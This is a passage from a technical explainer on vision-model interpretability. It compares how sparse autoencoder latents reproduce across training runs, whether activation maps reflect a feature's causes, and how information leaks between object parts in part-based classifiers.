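The ranking is the same under both matchings, as Choi and colleagues say, except that MP-SAE and iSAE swap places on direction similarity. The exact values are less certain than the ranking because another table in the paper gives ConSDL an activation correlation of 0.66 rather than 0.74 for the same configuration.

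MP-SAE shows why similar directions aren't enough. Its matched latents point in fairly similar directions, but their activations are only weakly correlated.

Neither matching uses the location of a response within an image. To examine location, Choi and colleagues divided one ImageNet photograph of animals with a handler into 14 by 14 patches. For each patch in each run, they dropped very weak latent activations and rescaled the rest to sum to 1. They compared patches by total variation, using these shares of latents instead of shares of parts, and grouped the patches into ten regions separately for each run.

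The regions were almost identical across the three pairs of runs, with adjusted Rand indices of 0.98, 0.98 and 0.97. The index is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for random ones. On a passage of text, the values were 0.83, 0.65 and 0.74.

This is only one photograph, and the regions are clusters of patches rather than labelled parts. Neighbouring patches also tend to have similar vectors before any sparse method is applied, so grouping the raw vectors would show how much of the agreement comes from the method. Two runs can also divide an image into the same regions even if no latent in one run corresponds to a latent in the other.

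The evidence for individual latents is two examples, both active on the same patch of an animal's head. One latent responded to animals touching each other, and its matches in the other runs had direction similarities of 0.75 and 0.79. The other responded to hearts and romantic images, and its matches had similarities of 0.90 and 0.70. A part profile might describe both as head latents.

One-to-one matching also fails if one run uses several latents for something that another run covers with one. With ConSDL, a golden retriever latent in a dictionary of 3,072 latents corresponded to six latents in a dictionary of 12,288, including ones for fur, tails and muzzle shapes. For pairs of these six, 32% to 50% of the images that activated either latent activated both. Part profiles could help show whether the larger dictionary has split a whole-dog latent by part. If it has, the profiles of the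 resulting latents should differ from each other, and their average should resemble the original latent's profile.

### Do matched features do the same thing?

Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, points out that two latents with the same direction can respond to different parts of an image. To test matches more directly, Li removed a latent's contribution from one layer of a vision model, recorded how the model's output changed, and repeated this with the latent's match from another training run. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first change.

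The fraction of pairs that passed was 12% at layer 6 of DINOv2, 41% at layer 11 of SigLIP (another image and text model) and 70% at layer 11 of DINOv2 with a dictionary half the size. When Li shuffled the matches among the same latents, none of 4,608 pairs passed, so the matching does find real counterparts, though it usually fails at layer 6 of DINOv2.

A formula for the difference in what the two latents add to the layer helps to explain the failures:

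1 + r² − 2rcρ.

Here c is the cosine similarity of the directions, ρ is the cosine similarity of the activations over all patches, and r is the ratio of their overall strength. Li predicted that a pair would pass if this value was at most 0.25, and the prediction was wrong for only 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. Responding on the same patches matters as much as having similar directions. For example, two latents with identical directions and equal strength have c = r = 1, but if ρ is 0.8, the value is 0.4 and the pair is predicted to fail.

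Li also tried to check whether matched latents have the same meaning, using COCO's outlines of whole objects. Only 3 to 65 of the 640 sampled latents in each setting had at least half their activation on one type of object, which Li considered too few to draw a conclusion. Among the few pairs in which both latents could be named, the names agreed for all 201 pairs that passed the removal test, but also for 29 of the 30 that failed. Two latents can therefore respond to the same type of object and still affect the model differently, and the same is probably true of parts.

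High similarity between runs can also be misleading. *Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) examined a type of sparse autoencoder meant to give more consistent latents and found that all its training runs had started from the same directions, so they agreed perfectly before training began. With different random starting points on a language model, the final distance between runs was about 0.35, compared with about 0.17 for an ordinary TopK autoencoder.

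They also found that cosine similarity depends on the choice of zero point. The cluster centres of DINOv2's vectors had an average pairwise cosine similarity of 0.30, which fell to zero after they subtracted the mean vector. Subtracting the average part profile would also help when comparing features, because it removes the similarity that comes from large parts.

Unmatched latents aren't necessarily noise. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 sparse autoencoders on the language model GPT-2. They counted a latent as reappearing in another run if that run had a latent whose direction had a similarity of at least 0.7 to the original's. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but most reappeared either almost always or almost never. The latents that rarely reappeared still spanned similar sets of directions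 in every run, as if each run had divided the same space differently. If this also happens in vision models, the combined part profile of a group of latents could be reproducible even when the individual profiles aren't.

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) reports that the average similarity of matched latents falls as the number of latents increases and rises with longer training. A large dictionary may also contain hundreds of latents that respond to heads, so part profiles alone can't identify a unique match. They are more useful for checking matches found by comparing directions or activations.

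### Telling a real difference from noise

A distance can't be negative, so random error makes features with identical profiles look different. Suppose two features have the same true profile, each independently responding only to the beak in half of all images and only to the wing in the rest. If you measure their profiles on nine images, as with CUB's test photographs for a single species in the study by Qi and colleagues, the total variation distance between them is 0.19 on average. With 100 images it is 0.06. If f and g were features like these, measured on nine images, the distance of 0.1 between them would therefore not be evidence of a real difference.

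Resampling the images shows how uncertain a comparison is, as it does for a single profile, but each resample must use the same images for both features. The difference in each part's share, which can be positive or negative, is a better test than the distance, whose interval almost never includes 0. Suppose f has 0.1 more of its heat on the beak than g, and this difference has a standard deviation of 0.3 across images. With nine images, the 95% interval runs from about −0.1 to 0.3, so the true difference may be 0. With 100 images, it runs from about 0.04 to 0.16.

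To test all the parts at once, you can swap the two features' part probabilities in randomly chosen images and recalculate the total variation distance. If repeated swaps often give a distance as large as the real one, the difference could easily be due to chance.

What to resample depends on the claim. Li resampled the latents 2,000 times, keeping the trained autoencoders fixed, and got an interval of 9.6% to 14.2% for the 12% figure. The interval covers variation from the choice of latents, but not variation between training runs.

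A search for unusual pairs will turn up some that look unusual only by chance. Li found eight pairs where the formula and the removal test had repeatedly disagreed, and tested them again on 250 new photographs. The two methods still disagreed on only one pair. Likewise, if you search thousands of latents for the two with the most similar profiles, you should measure that pair again on images you didn't use in the search.

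A small distance also needs a control, since two features can have similar profiles just because both have heat on large parts near the centre of the image. One control is to assign each of one feature's heatmaps to a different photograph, which keeps the heatmap's shape and its tendency to be near the centre but breaks its alignment with the bird. Shuffling individual pixels is less suitable because it turns a compact spot into an almost uniform map. The similarity depends on where the parts are if the total variation between f and g rises from 0.1 to 0.5 when g's heatmaps are reassigned, but not if it stays at about 0.1.

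Finally, both features must be measured on the same images with the same part labels. The earlier example of a feature that responds to both beak and legs, but only to the beak when the legs are hidden, had a profile of 0.7 and 0.3 because 60% of the photographs showed the legs. If all the photographs showed the legs, its profile would be 0.5 and 0.5. The total variation between these two profiles of the same feature is 0.2, twice the distance between f and g. The labels must match because merging labels can lower the total variation but never raise it.

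## Does the place where a feature lights up show what it depends on?

A part profile records only where a feature responds. If a latent's heat lies on the beak, the profile doesn't establish that the beak's pixels made it respond, or that the model uses it to recognise birds by their beaks. Any of these three claims can be true while the others are false, so each needs its own test.

| | Question | Test |
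|---|---|---|
| Location | On which patches is the feature's value high? | Read the activation map |
| Cause | Which pixels make the value high? | Change pixels and measure the feature |
| Effect | Does the feature influence the model's output? | Change the feature and measure the output |

Some latents in DINOv2 fire in one part of an image but depend on another. In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder with 32,000 latents on the model's vectors and ranked the latents by how much they contribute to each ImageNet class. For rabbits, foxes and cats, one of the top three latents fires on the surroundings but not on the animal. It stops firing if the animal is missing from the image, so it isn't a background detector. Fel and colleagues call such latents "Elsewhere" concepts.

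To find what causes the latent to activate, they covered random portions of an image thousands of times and recorded the latent's value each time. They scored each pixel by the latent's average value over the masks that left it visible, and the highest-scoring pixels were on the animal. The latent therefore activates on the background, but the animal causes the activation, which supports the animal's class.

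A part profile would assign nearly all of this latent's heat to the context category, which would wrongly suggest that the latent depends on the surroundings.

The classifier averages DINOv2's vectors over all patches, so evidence for "rabbit" counts equally wherever it is stored. A latent that fires on most of the background also has a high average activation, which raises its rank. Fel and colleagues show only a few examples and don't count how many of the 32,000 latents behave this way.

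### Tracing a latent back to the pixels

Causal Feature Explanation is a three-step method for finding what causes a latent to activate. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) developed it for CLIP in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, using a separate sparse autoencoder for each layer.

1. Run the model on an image I and take the value zₖ of latent k at the patch where it is highest.
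2. Use an attribution method to give each input patch p a score A(p | zₖ, I), which estimates how much that patch contributed to the value.
3. Collect the scores into a map, the latent's effective receptive field: ERFₖ(I) = {(p, A(p | zₖ, I))} for all patches p.

In a vision transformer, the ordinary receptive field is the whole image, so it isn't informative. The effective receptive field shows which patches affected a latent's value in a given image. The preferred attribution method, AttnLRP, starts from that value and distributes it backward through the autoencoder and the transformer's layers, including the attention connections, until it reaches the input patches.

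Han and colleagues describe a latent they call "Despair". Its highest activation is on a patch of floor in the background, but its effective receptive field points to spilled pills elsewhere in the picture. They report that it fires only when spilled pills appear together with a frowning face. Someone who looked only at the activation map might call it a floor latent. Another latent looks like a detector of open mouths but also depends on the eyes and nose, so they interpret it as a detector of roaring faces.

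Attribution calculations can be wrong, so Han and colleagues test them by starting with a blank image, inserting the original patches in order of importance, and measuring how quickly the latent's value recovers. The score is the area under the recovery curve.

For example, suppose an image has five patches (floor, wall, hand, pills and face). A latent's value is 3 if only the pills are visible, 10 if both the pills and the face are visible, and 0 without the pills. Yet the latent fires most strongly on the floor and the wall.

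| Order of insertion | Latent's value after each patch | Average, as a share of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| By activation: floor, wall, hand, pills, face | 0, 0, 0, 3, 10 | 0.26 |
| By attribution: pills, face, hand, floor, wall | 3, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 0.86 |

In the real tests, inserting patches in order of attribution restored the activations much faster than inserting them in order of activation, and AttnLRP did better than three other attribution methods. The improvement was modest for latents that fire in the same place as their cause. Han and colleagues give these results as charts without exact values. The test also uses mostly blank images, which are unlike anything CLIP trained on. It shows that the chosen patches are enough to restore the activation, but not that removing them would lower it, since other patches might be able to replace them.

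They also estimated how common the problem is by checking the first 100 latents in each layer for ones whose most active patches didn't match the effective receptive field. Such latents were rare before layer 9, and all of them fired only on the class token. The share peaked at about 14% in layer 22, where the mismatched latents included abstract ones such as "knight in armour" and "three".

With 100 latents, the 95% confidence interval around 14% is about 8% to 22% from sampling error alone. The first 100 may also be unrepresentative, because Han and colleagues used Matryoshka autoencoders, in which the earliest latents have to reconstruct the vectors on their own and therefore tend to represent broad concepts. Han and colleagues acknowledge that judging a mismatch by eye is subjective.

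Replacing the activation map in a part profile with an effective receptive field would show which parts cause the response instead of where it occurs. This requires a forward and a backward pass for each latent and image, and the profile would be only as reliable as the attribution method.

### The same problem in convolutional networks

Distant pixels can also influence a feature without attention. The upper layers of a convolutional network have large receptive fields, so a prototype's activation in one cell of ProtoPNet's grid can depend on pixels far outside that cell.

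Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, measure how much a prototype's activation depends on pixels outside the region where it lights up. They find the most active prototype in an image and draw the box that ProtoPNet would show to a user, which contains the top 10% of the enlarged activation map. An algorithm then makes small changes to the pixels outside the box to lower the prototype's activation as much as possible. If the activation depended only on the pixels in the box, these changes would not affect it.

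Two of their measures are the relative fall in activation and the change in location, which is 1 minus the intersection over union of the boxes before and after. If the box moves sideways by half its width, the intersection over union is one third and the location change is 0.67. In one of their examples, the activation fell by 75% although every pixel in the box stayed the same.

These changes are adversarial, so the test shows how much the surroundings can influence a prototype, not how much they do in ordinary photographs. As a remedy, Sacha and colleagues propose running each training image through the network a second time, with everything outside the prototype's active region masked, and penalising differences between the two activation maps.

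### Measuring leakage between parts

These tests examine one feature at a time. *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability* addresses the more general question of whether the vectors at one part of an object contain information about its other parts. The paper calls this intra-object leakage. "Metonymy" is a figure of speech in which one thing stands for something related to it, as when "the crown" means the monarchy.

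The measurement uses attributes of particular parts, such as a hooked bill or a blue wing. If the wing's vector contains only information about the wing, it should predict wing attributes well and bill attributes poorly. To test this, the researchers used PDiscoFormer to divide each bird into regions, and matched the regions to seven labelled parts by the labelled points they contain. For each region, they trained a linear classifier to predict all the attributes from that region's vector.

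Part specificity compares predictions from the right regions with predictions from the wrong ones. For a labelled part g,

PS_g = (mean mAP_g of matching regions) − (mean mAP_g of other regions),

where mAP_g is the mean average precision for the attributes of part g. The final score is the average over all parts. It is 0 if the tail's vector predicts the shape of the bill as well as the bill's own vector does, with the same holding for every other part.

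The researchers computed the score in two ways. In late masking, the whole image goes through the model, and the mask then selects which patch vectors to average. By then, attention has mixed information between patches. In early masking, the mask limits attention in every layer, so a part's patches exchange information only with each other and with their own copy of the class token. The part's representation can't contain anything from the pixels of other parts.

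The table gives part specificity for four of the models on CUB and on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces with attributes such as "wearing hat" and "smiling".

| Model | CUB, late | CUB, early | CelebA, late | CelebA, early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.019 | 0.070 | 0.036 | 0.266 |
| DINOv2 | 0.032 | 0.062 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CLIP | 0.025 | 0.062 | 0.040 | 0.272 |
| MAE | 0.033 | 0.040 | 0.061 | 0.241 |

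Averaged over the seven models tested both ways, early masking gives about twice the specificity on CUB and seven times on CelebA. The gap varies considerably between models, and on CUB it almost disappears for MAE, a model trained to fill in missing patches.

### Leakage or real correlation?

A low part specificity doesn't prove leakage, because the attributes of different parts can be correlated. Birds with black wings often have black heads, so a person who saw only the head could often guess the colour of the wing. A model with no leakage could make the same guess and get a low score.

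Early masking separates the two explanations because it removes the leakage but keeps the correlations in the data, such as black heads occurring with black wings. The invented values below are for predicting wing attributes.

| | From the wing | From the head | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late masking | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.02 |
| Early masking | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.07 |

The head's 0.32 under early masking comes from real correlations, because the model had no access to the wing. The additional 0.06 under late masking requires information from the wing's pixels. The comparison also explains why, in real data, CUB's early scores are so much lower than CelebA's. A bird's head and wing colours are related, while whether a person wears a hat is only weakly related to whether they are smiling.

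The comparison is imperfect because late masking averages the part's patch vectors, while early masking uses the part's own class token. The paper leaves two models out of the early-masking test because they lack a class token. If class tokens represent attributes better than averaged patch vectors do, some of the gap comes from that difference rather than from leakage. Averaging the patch vectors under early masking too would settle this.

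### Chest X-rays

Part specificity requires each attribute to belong to a fixed part, but a lung lesion can be anywhere in the lungs. For such cases, *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability* defines a second measure, most predictive part overlap. For each image that shows a given finding, it takes the discovered region whose vector predicts that finding most strongly and checks whether this region overlaps with the area that radiologists outlined. In symbols, for attribute a,

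MPPOₐ = (images where the most predictive region overlaps the outline) / (images with attribute a).

The final score is the average over attributes. RAD-DINO, a model trained on chest X-rays, scored 0.53 with late masking and 0.62 with early masking, averaged over ten findings. With late masking, the region with the strongest evidence therefore missed the outlined area in nearly half the cases.

Some changes for individual findings are based on very few images. The score for pneumothorax (air around the lung) rose from 0.40 to 0.90, but all the published scores for this finding are multiples of 0.1, which suggests there were only about ten images. For lung lesions, the score fell from 0.43 to 0.36, which would be a difference of one image out of 14.

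The paper also trains a two-stage model, which finds the parts in its first stage and processes each one separately in its second. The second stage has three versions, shown here with a single-stage model for comparison.

| Model | Overlap on chest X-rays |
|---|---|
| Single stage | 0.58 |
| Two stages, soft masks | 0.28 |
| Two stages, hard masks | 0.56 |
| Two stages, hard masks with soft gradients | 0.76 |

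Soft masks let some information through from outside the part. Hard masks block it completely, but they give training no signal that a mask should grow. The best version predicts with hard masks and calculates its training gradients as if they were soft.

The increase from 0.58 to 0.76 can't be due to isolation alone, because ordinary hard masks isolate the parts just as strictly and scored 0.56. The best version also produced the largest masks, with parts that covered both lungs, while the other versions' parts often covered only the left one. Larger masks have an advantage because any overlap with the outline counts, however small. The smaller rise from 0.53 to 0.62 is better evidence about leakage, because both scores use the same masks.

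Using only the isolated second stage lowered performance at predicting attributes from 34.7 to 34.2 on CUB, from 72.0 to 63.5 on CelebA and from 87.6 to 81.0 on the X-rays. Adding the predictions of both stages gave better results than the single-stage model on all three datasets, including 88.4 on the X-rays. But the first stage uses late masking, so the combined prediction can again depend on leaked information.

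### Can a heatmap still be right about position?

An activation map can be read as showing only where a latent responds, not what causes the response. If a latent's value is high on beak patches and low elsewhere, a profile of 90% beak correctly describes where it responds, whatever information those patches contain. *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability* concedes that a map can mark the right part while the underlying vector holds information from other parts.

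Under this defence, the profile still describes position, but it can't do most of what people want to use it for. You could no longer predict that covering the beak would switch the latent off, or that recolouring the legs would leave it unchanged. A doctor who sees a heatmap on the correct part of a lung couldn't conclude that the tissue there led to the diagnosis, since the vector might carry information about a chest drain elsewhere.

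A model may also have good reason to use context. A patch of brown fur could belong to a cat's tail, its leg or a different animal, and the model can identify it only from its surroundings. Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, tested how much this matters. They studied LLaVA, which passes CLIP's patch vectors to a language model, on 2,840 labelled parts of animals and people. For each part, they converted the vectors of its patches into a ranking of words and scored how high the part's name came. The top word scores 1, and a word ranked tenth out of 32,000 scores about 0.78.

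They then blocked attention between the part's patches and the rest of the image.

| Where they blocked attention | How well the part's name could still be recovered |
|---|---|
| In the language model only | Slightly worse |
| In CLIP only | Somewhat worse, because the language model restores most of it |
| In both | Much worse |

The top row implies that CLIP's patch vectors already contain most of the information about which part they show. The bottom row implies that much of this information comes from context. Context matters less for some parts, such as a person's leg, which remained almost as easy to identify on its own.

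A latent for cat tails may therefore have to depend on the rest of the cat to fire only on tails, and it would be unreasonable to call that dependence a fault. This reasoning doesn't justify a vector at the beak that reveals the colour of the legs. Takishita and colleagues measured whether a part's name can be recovered, not whether its vector contains the properties of other parts, so their results explain why some mixing is useful but don't justify all of it.

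### Isolating the parts of whole classifiers

Leakage might be harmless if classifiers ignored the leaked information. Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026), in *Keeping Parts Honest*, checked this for classifiers that explain their predictions through parts or prototypes. They separately encoded each region that a classifier uses in its explanation, removing all other patches from the input to attention. They tested each network with its original weights and again after retraining its last layers on regions isolated in this way. The table gives percent accuracy on CUB. All four networks, including this version of ProtoPNet, have transformer backbones.

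| Network | Original | Isolated | Isolated and retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 82.9 | 42.6 | 54.3 |
| ProtoPFormer | 84.0 | 35.7 | 43.1 |
| ProtoViT | 82.5 | 0.7 | 15.4 |
| PDiscoFormer | 88.8 | 55.9 | 85.1 |

The drop in the "isolated" column overstates how much the networks depend on leaked information, because they weren't trained on isolated regions. PDiscoFormer lost 33 points, but retraining brought it to within 4 points of its original accuracy, so its parts contain nearly enough information on their own. The three prototype networks remained 29 to 67 points below their original accuracy, but they explain predictions with smaller regions, which contain less information. When Tomczyk and colleagues used their own, larger parts with ProtoViT, its accuracy under isolation rose to 44.8%.

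They also measured leakage by editing the image. Let eₙ(x) be the evidence that a network credits to part n in image x, xₙ the image with everything except part n removed, and x₋ₙ the image with only part n removed. Then

conflation = Σ |eₙ(xₙ) − eₙ(x)| / Σ |eₙ(x)|,
retained evidence = Σ |eₙ(x₋ₙ)| / Σ |eₙ(x)|.

Conflation is 0 if a part's evidence doesn't depend on the other parts. Retained evidence should be close to 0, since a part removed from the image can't provide evidence. For the part and prototype networks, conflation ranged from 8% to 52% and retained evidence from 62% to 108%, depending on the network and on whether grey, blur or noise replaced the pixels.

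Tomczyk and colleagues conclude that the retained evidence comes from the rest of the image, but this doesn't follow for every network. ProtoViT retained 82.5% of a part's evidence when grey pixels replaced the part, but the evidence also changed by only 9.8% when they replaced everything else. If most of the evidence came from the rest of the image, the second change should be much larger. Either the same information is available in both places, or ProtoViT's similarity scores have a high minimum that hardly depends on the image. Retained evidence is therefore ambiguous unless conflation is also high.

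Their own network, IsoPartFormer, provides a better comparison because they trained it both with and without isolation. It divides the object into six parts, encodes each separately, and adds terms for pairs of parts. With full attention, it had a conflation of 20.4% and retained 86.0% of the evidence. With isolation, the figures were 0% and 5.9%, and accuracy on CUB was only 0.7 points lower. Since the architecture was the same, attention between parts must account for most of the difference.

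### Which regions are enough for the classifier?

Knowing what causes a feature doesn't show whether the model uses it. Qi and colleagues used a masking test on 30 bird species to examine this. They blacked out every pixel whose heat was below 5% of the heatmap's maximum, filled the black areas with an inpainting algorithm, and ran the original classifier on the result. They compared the regions selected by the five x-features with those selected by a single heatmap of the classifier's output.

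| Threshold | Whole image | X-feature regions | Single heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.880 | 0.876 | 0.792 |
| 5% | 0.880 | 0.843 | 0.674 |
| 10% | 0.880 | 0.777 | 0.548 |
| 30% | 0.880 | 0.410 | 0.183 |

At the 5% threshold, the x-feature regions preserved 96% of the original accuracy, compared with 77% for the single heatmap. The x-features therefore cover most of what the classifier depends on, while the single heatmap often misses some of it.

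Inpainting avoids large black areas, which are unfamiliar to the classifier and could lower accuracy on their own. But it also adds content that the heatmaps didn't select. If the x-features keep a bird's head, wing and tail, the algorithm can join them into a nearly complete bird by continuing the colours and outlines. It can reconstruct much less from a single patch of the head. Some of the x-features' advantage may therefore come from the inpainting. Repeating the test with blurred or average-coloured filling would show how much.

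Five heatmaps also usually cover more of the image than one. Qi and colleagues don't report how much of each image stayed visible. The single heatmap at 1% (0.792) does slightly better than the x-features at 10% (0.777). A fairer test would set the thresholds so that both methods keep the same area visible, and would include randomly placed regions of that size.

The test also covers all five x-features together, so it doesn't measure the effect of any one of them. Qi and colleagues publish a contribution for each x-feature, but only to the explanation network's copy of the score. The x-features aren't inside the classifier, so nobody can remove one and see how the classifier responds.

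### Adding up contributions by part

To connect parts with effects inside a classifier, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Neural Networks Semantically and Quantitatively*, divide the classifier's score among its filters and then add up the filters that belong to the same part. They use convolutional networks whose top filters were trained to respond to one part each, and people look at pictures of each filter's responses to name the part. A second network, the explainer, approximates the score ŷ as

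ŷ ≈ Σᵢ αᵢyᵢ + b.

Here yᵢ is the sum of filter i's activations over the image, αᵢ is a weight that the explainer calculates for each image, and b is a constant. A part's contribution is the sum of αᵢyᵢ over all the filters labeled with that part. This contribution accounts for how strongly each filter influences the score, which a part profile does not.

Many different weights can reproduce the same score, and without guidance the explainer tends to attribute the score to only a few filters. Chen and colleagues therefore start its training near weights estimated from the classifier's gradients. In VGG16, this raised the entropy of the contributions from 4.39 to 5.93, equivalent to going from about 81 to 377 effective filters out of 512.

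More evenly spread contributions aren't necessarily more accurate, so they also checked the results by removing filters. For each part, they set all its filters to zero and recorded how far the score fell. They then rescaled these drops to add up to the whole score. Suppose a dog's score is 20, and removing the head, torso and leg filters lowers it by 6, 3 and 1. These drops add up to 10, so they are doubled to give reference contributions of 12, 6 and 2. If the explainer gives 11, 7 and 2, its errors are 5%, 5% and 0% of the score.

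For dogs, the average error was 8.9% of the score, compared with 16.4% for an explainer without the guidance. The errors were largest for the eyes (18.1%) and for the mouth and nose (15.3%), and smallest for the torso (1.9%). The rescaling hides some uncertainty. In the example, removing the three groups one at a time accounts for only half the score, because the remaining filters can partly replace the missing ones, and there is no rule for dividing the other half.

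Removing filters shows their effect, but they are still labeled "head" because of where they respond. If a filter labeled "head" actually depends on the dog's torso, Chen and colleagues would attribute its contribution to the head, and their removal test wouldn't reveal the mistake.

### Predicting what happens when a part is removed

Removing a part from the image, rather than a filter from the network, tests whether the prediction depends on that part. Tomczyk and colleagues did this on 200 CUB photographs. They ranked the parts by the contribution each network assigned to them, then by how much the prediction changed when they removed each part's pixels, and compared the two rankings. A rank correlation of 1 means that the rankings agree completely.

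| Network | Consistency score | Rank correlation of claimed and actual effects |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 2.5 | 0.17 |
| ProtoViT | 30.0 | 0.11 |
| PDiscoFormer | 49.2 | 0.34 |
| Non-parametric prototypes | 63.0 | 0.23 |
| IsoPartFormer | 67.8 | 0.94 |

The network in the fourth row comes from *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning*. Its parts are among the most consistent, but the contributions it assigns to them barely predict what happens when a part is removed. So a feature that lights up on the same part from image to image doesn't necessarily depend on that part.

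IsoPartFormer's 0.94 is largely a result of its design, because the model's score is an exact sum of terms that each depend on one part or one pair. Removing a part therefore mainly affects the terms that involve it. In a simpler version with a frozen backbone and no pair terms, encoding the parts separately was enough to raise the agreement between claimed and actual effects from 0.53 to 0.85.

But separate encoding doesn't always help. SOP, another network in the comparison, encodes groups of patches separately. Its conflation is only 1.7%, so its evidence comes almost entirely from the regions it shows. Yet the sizes of the contributions it reports barely correlate with how much the prediction would change without those regions (rank correlation 0.04).
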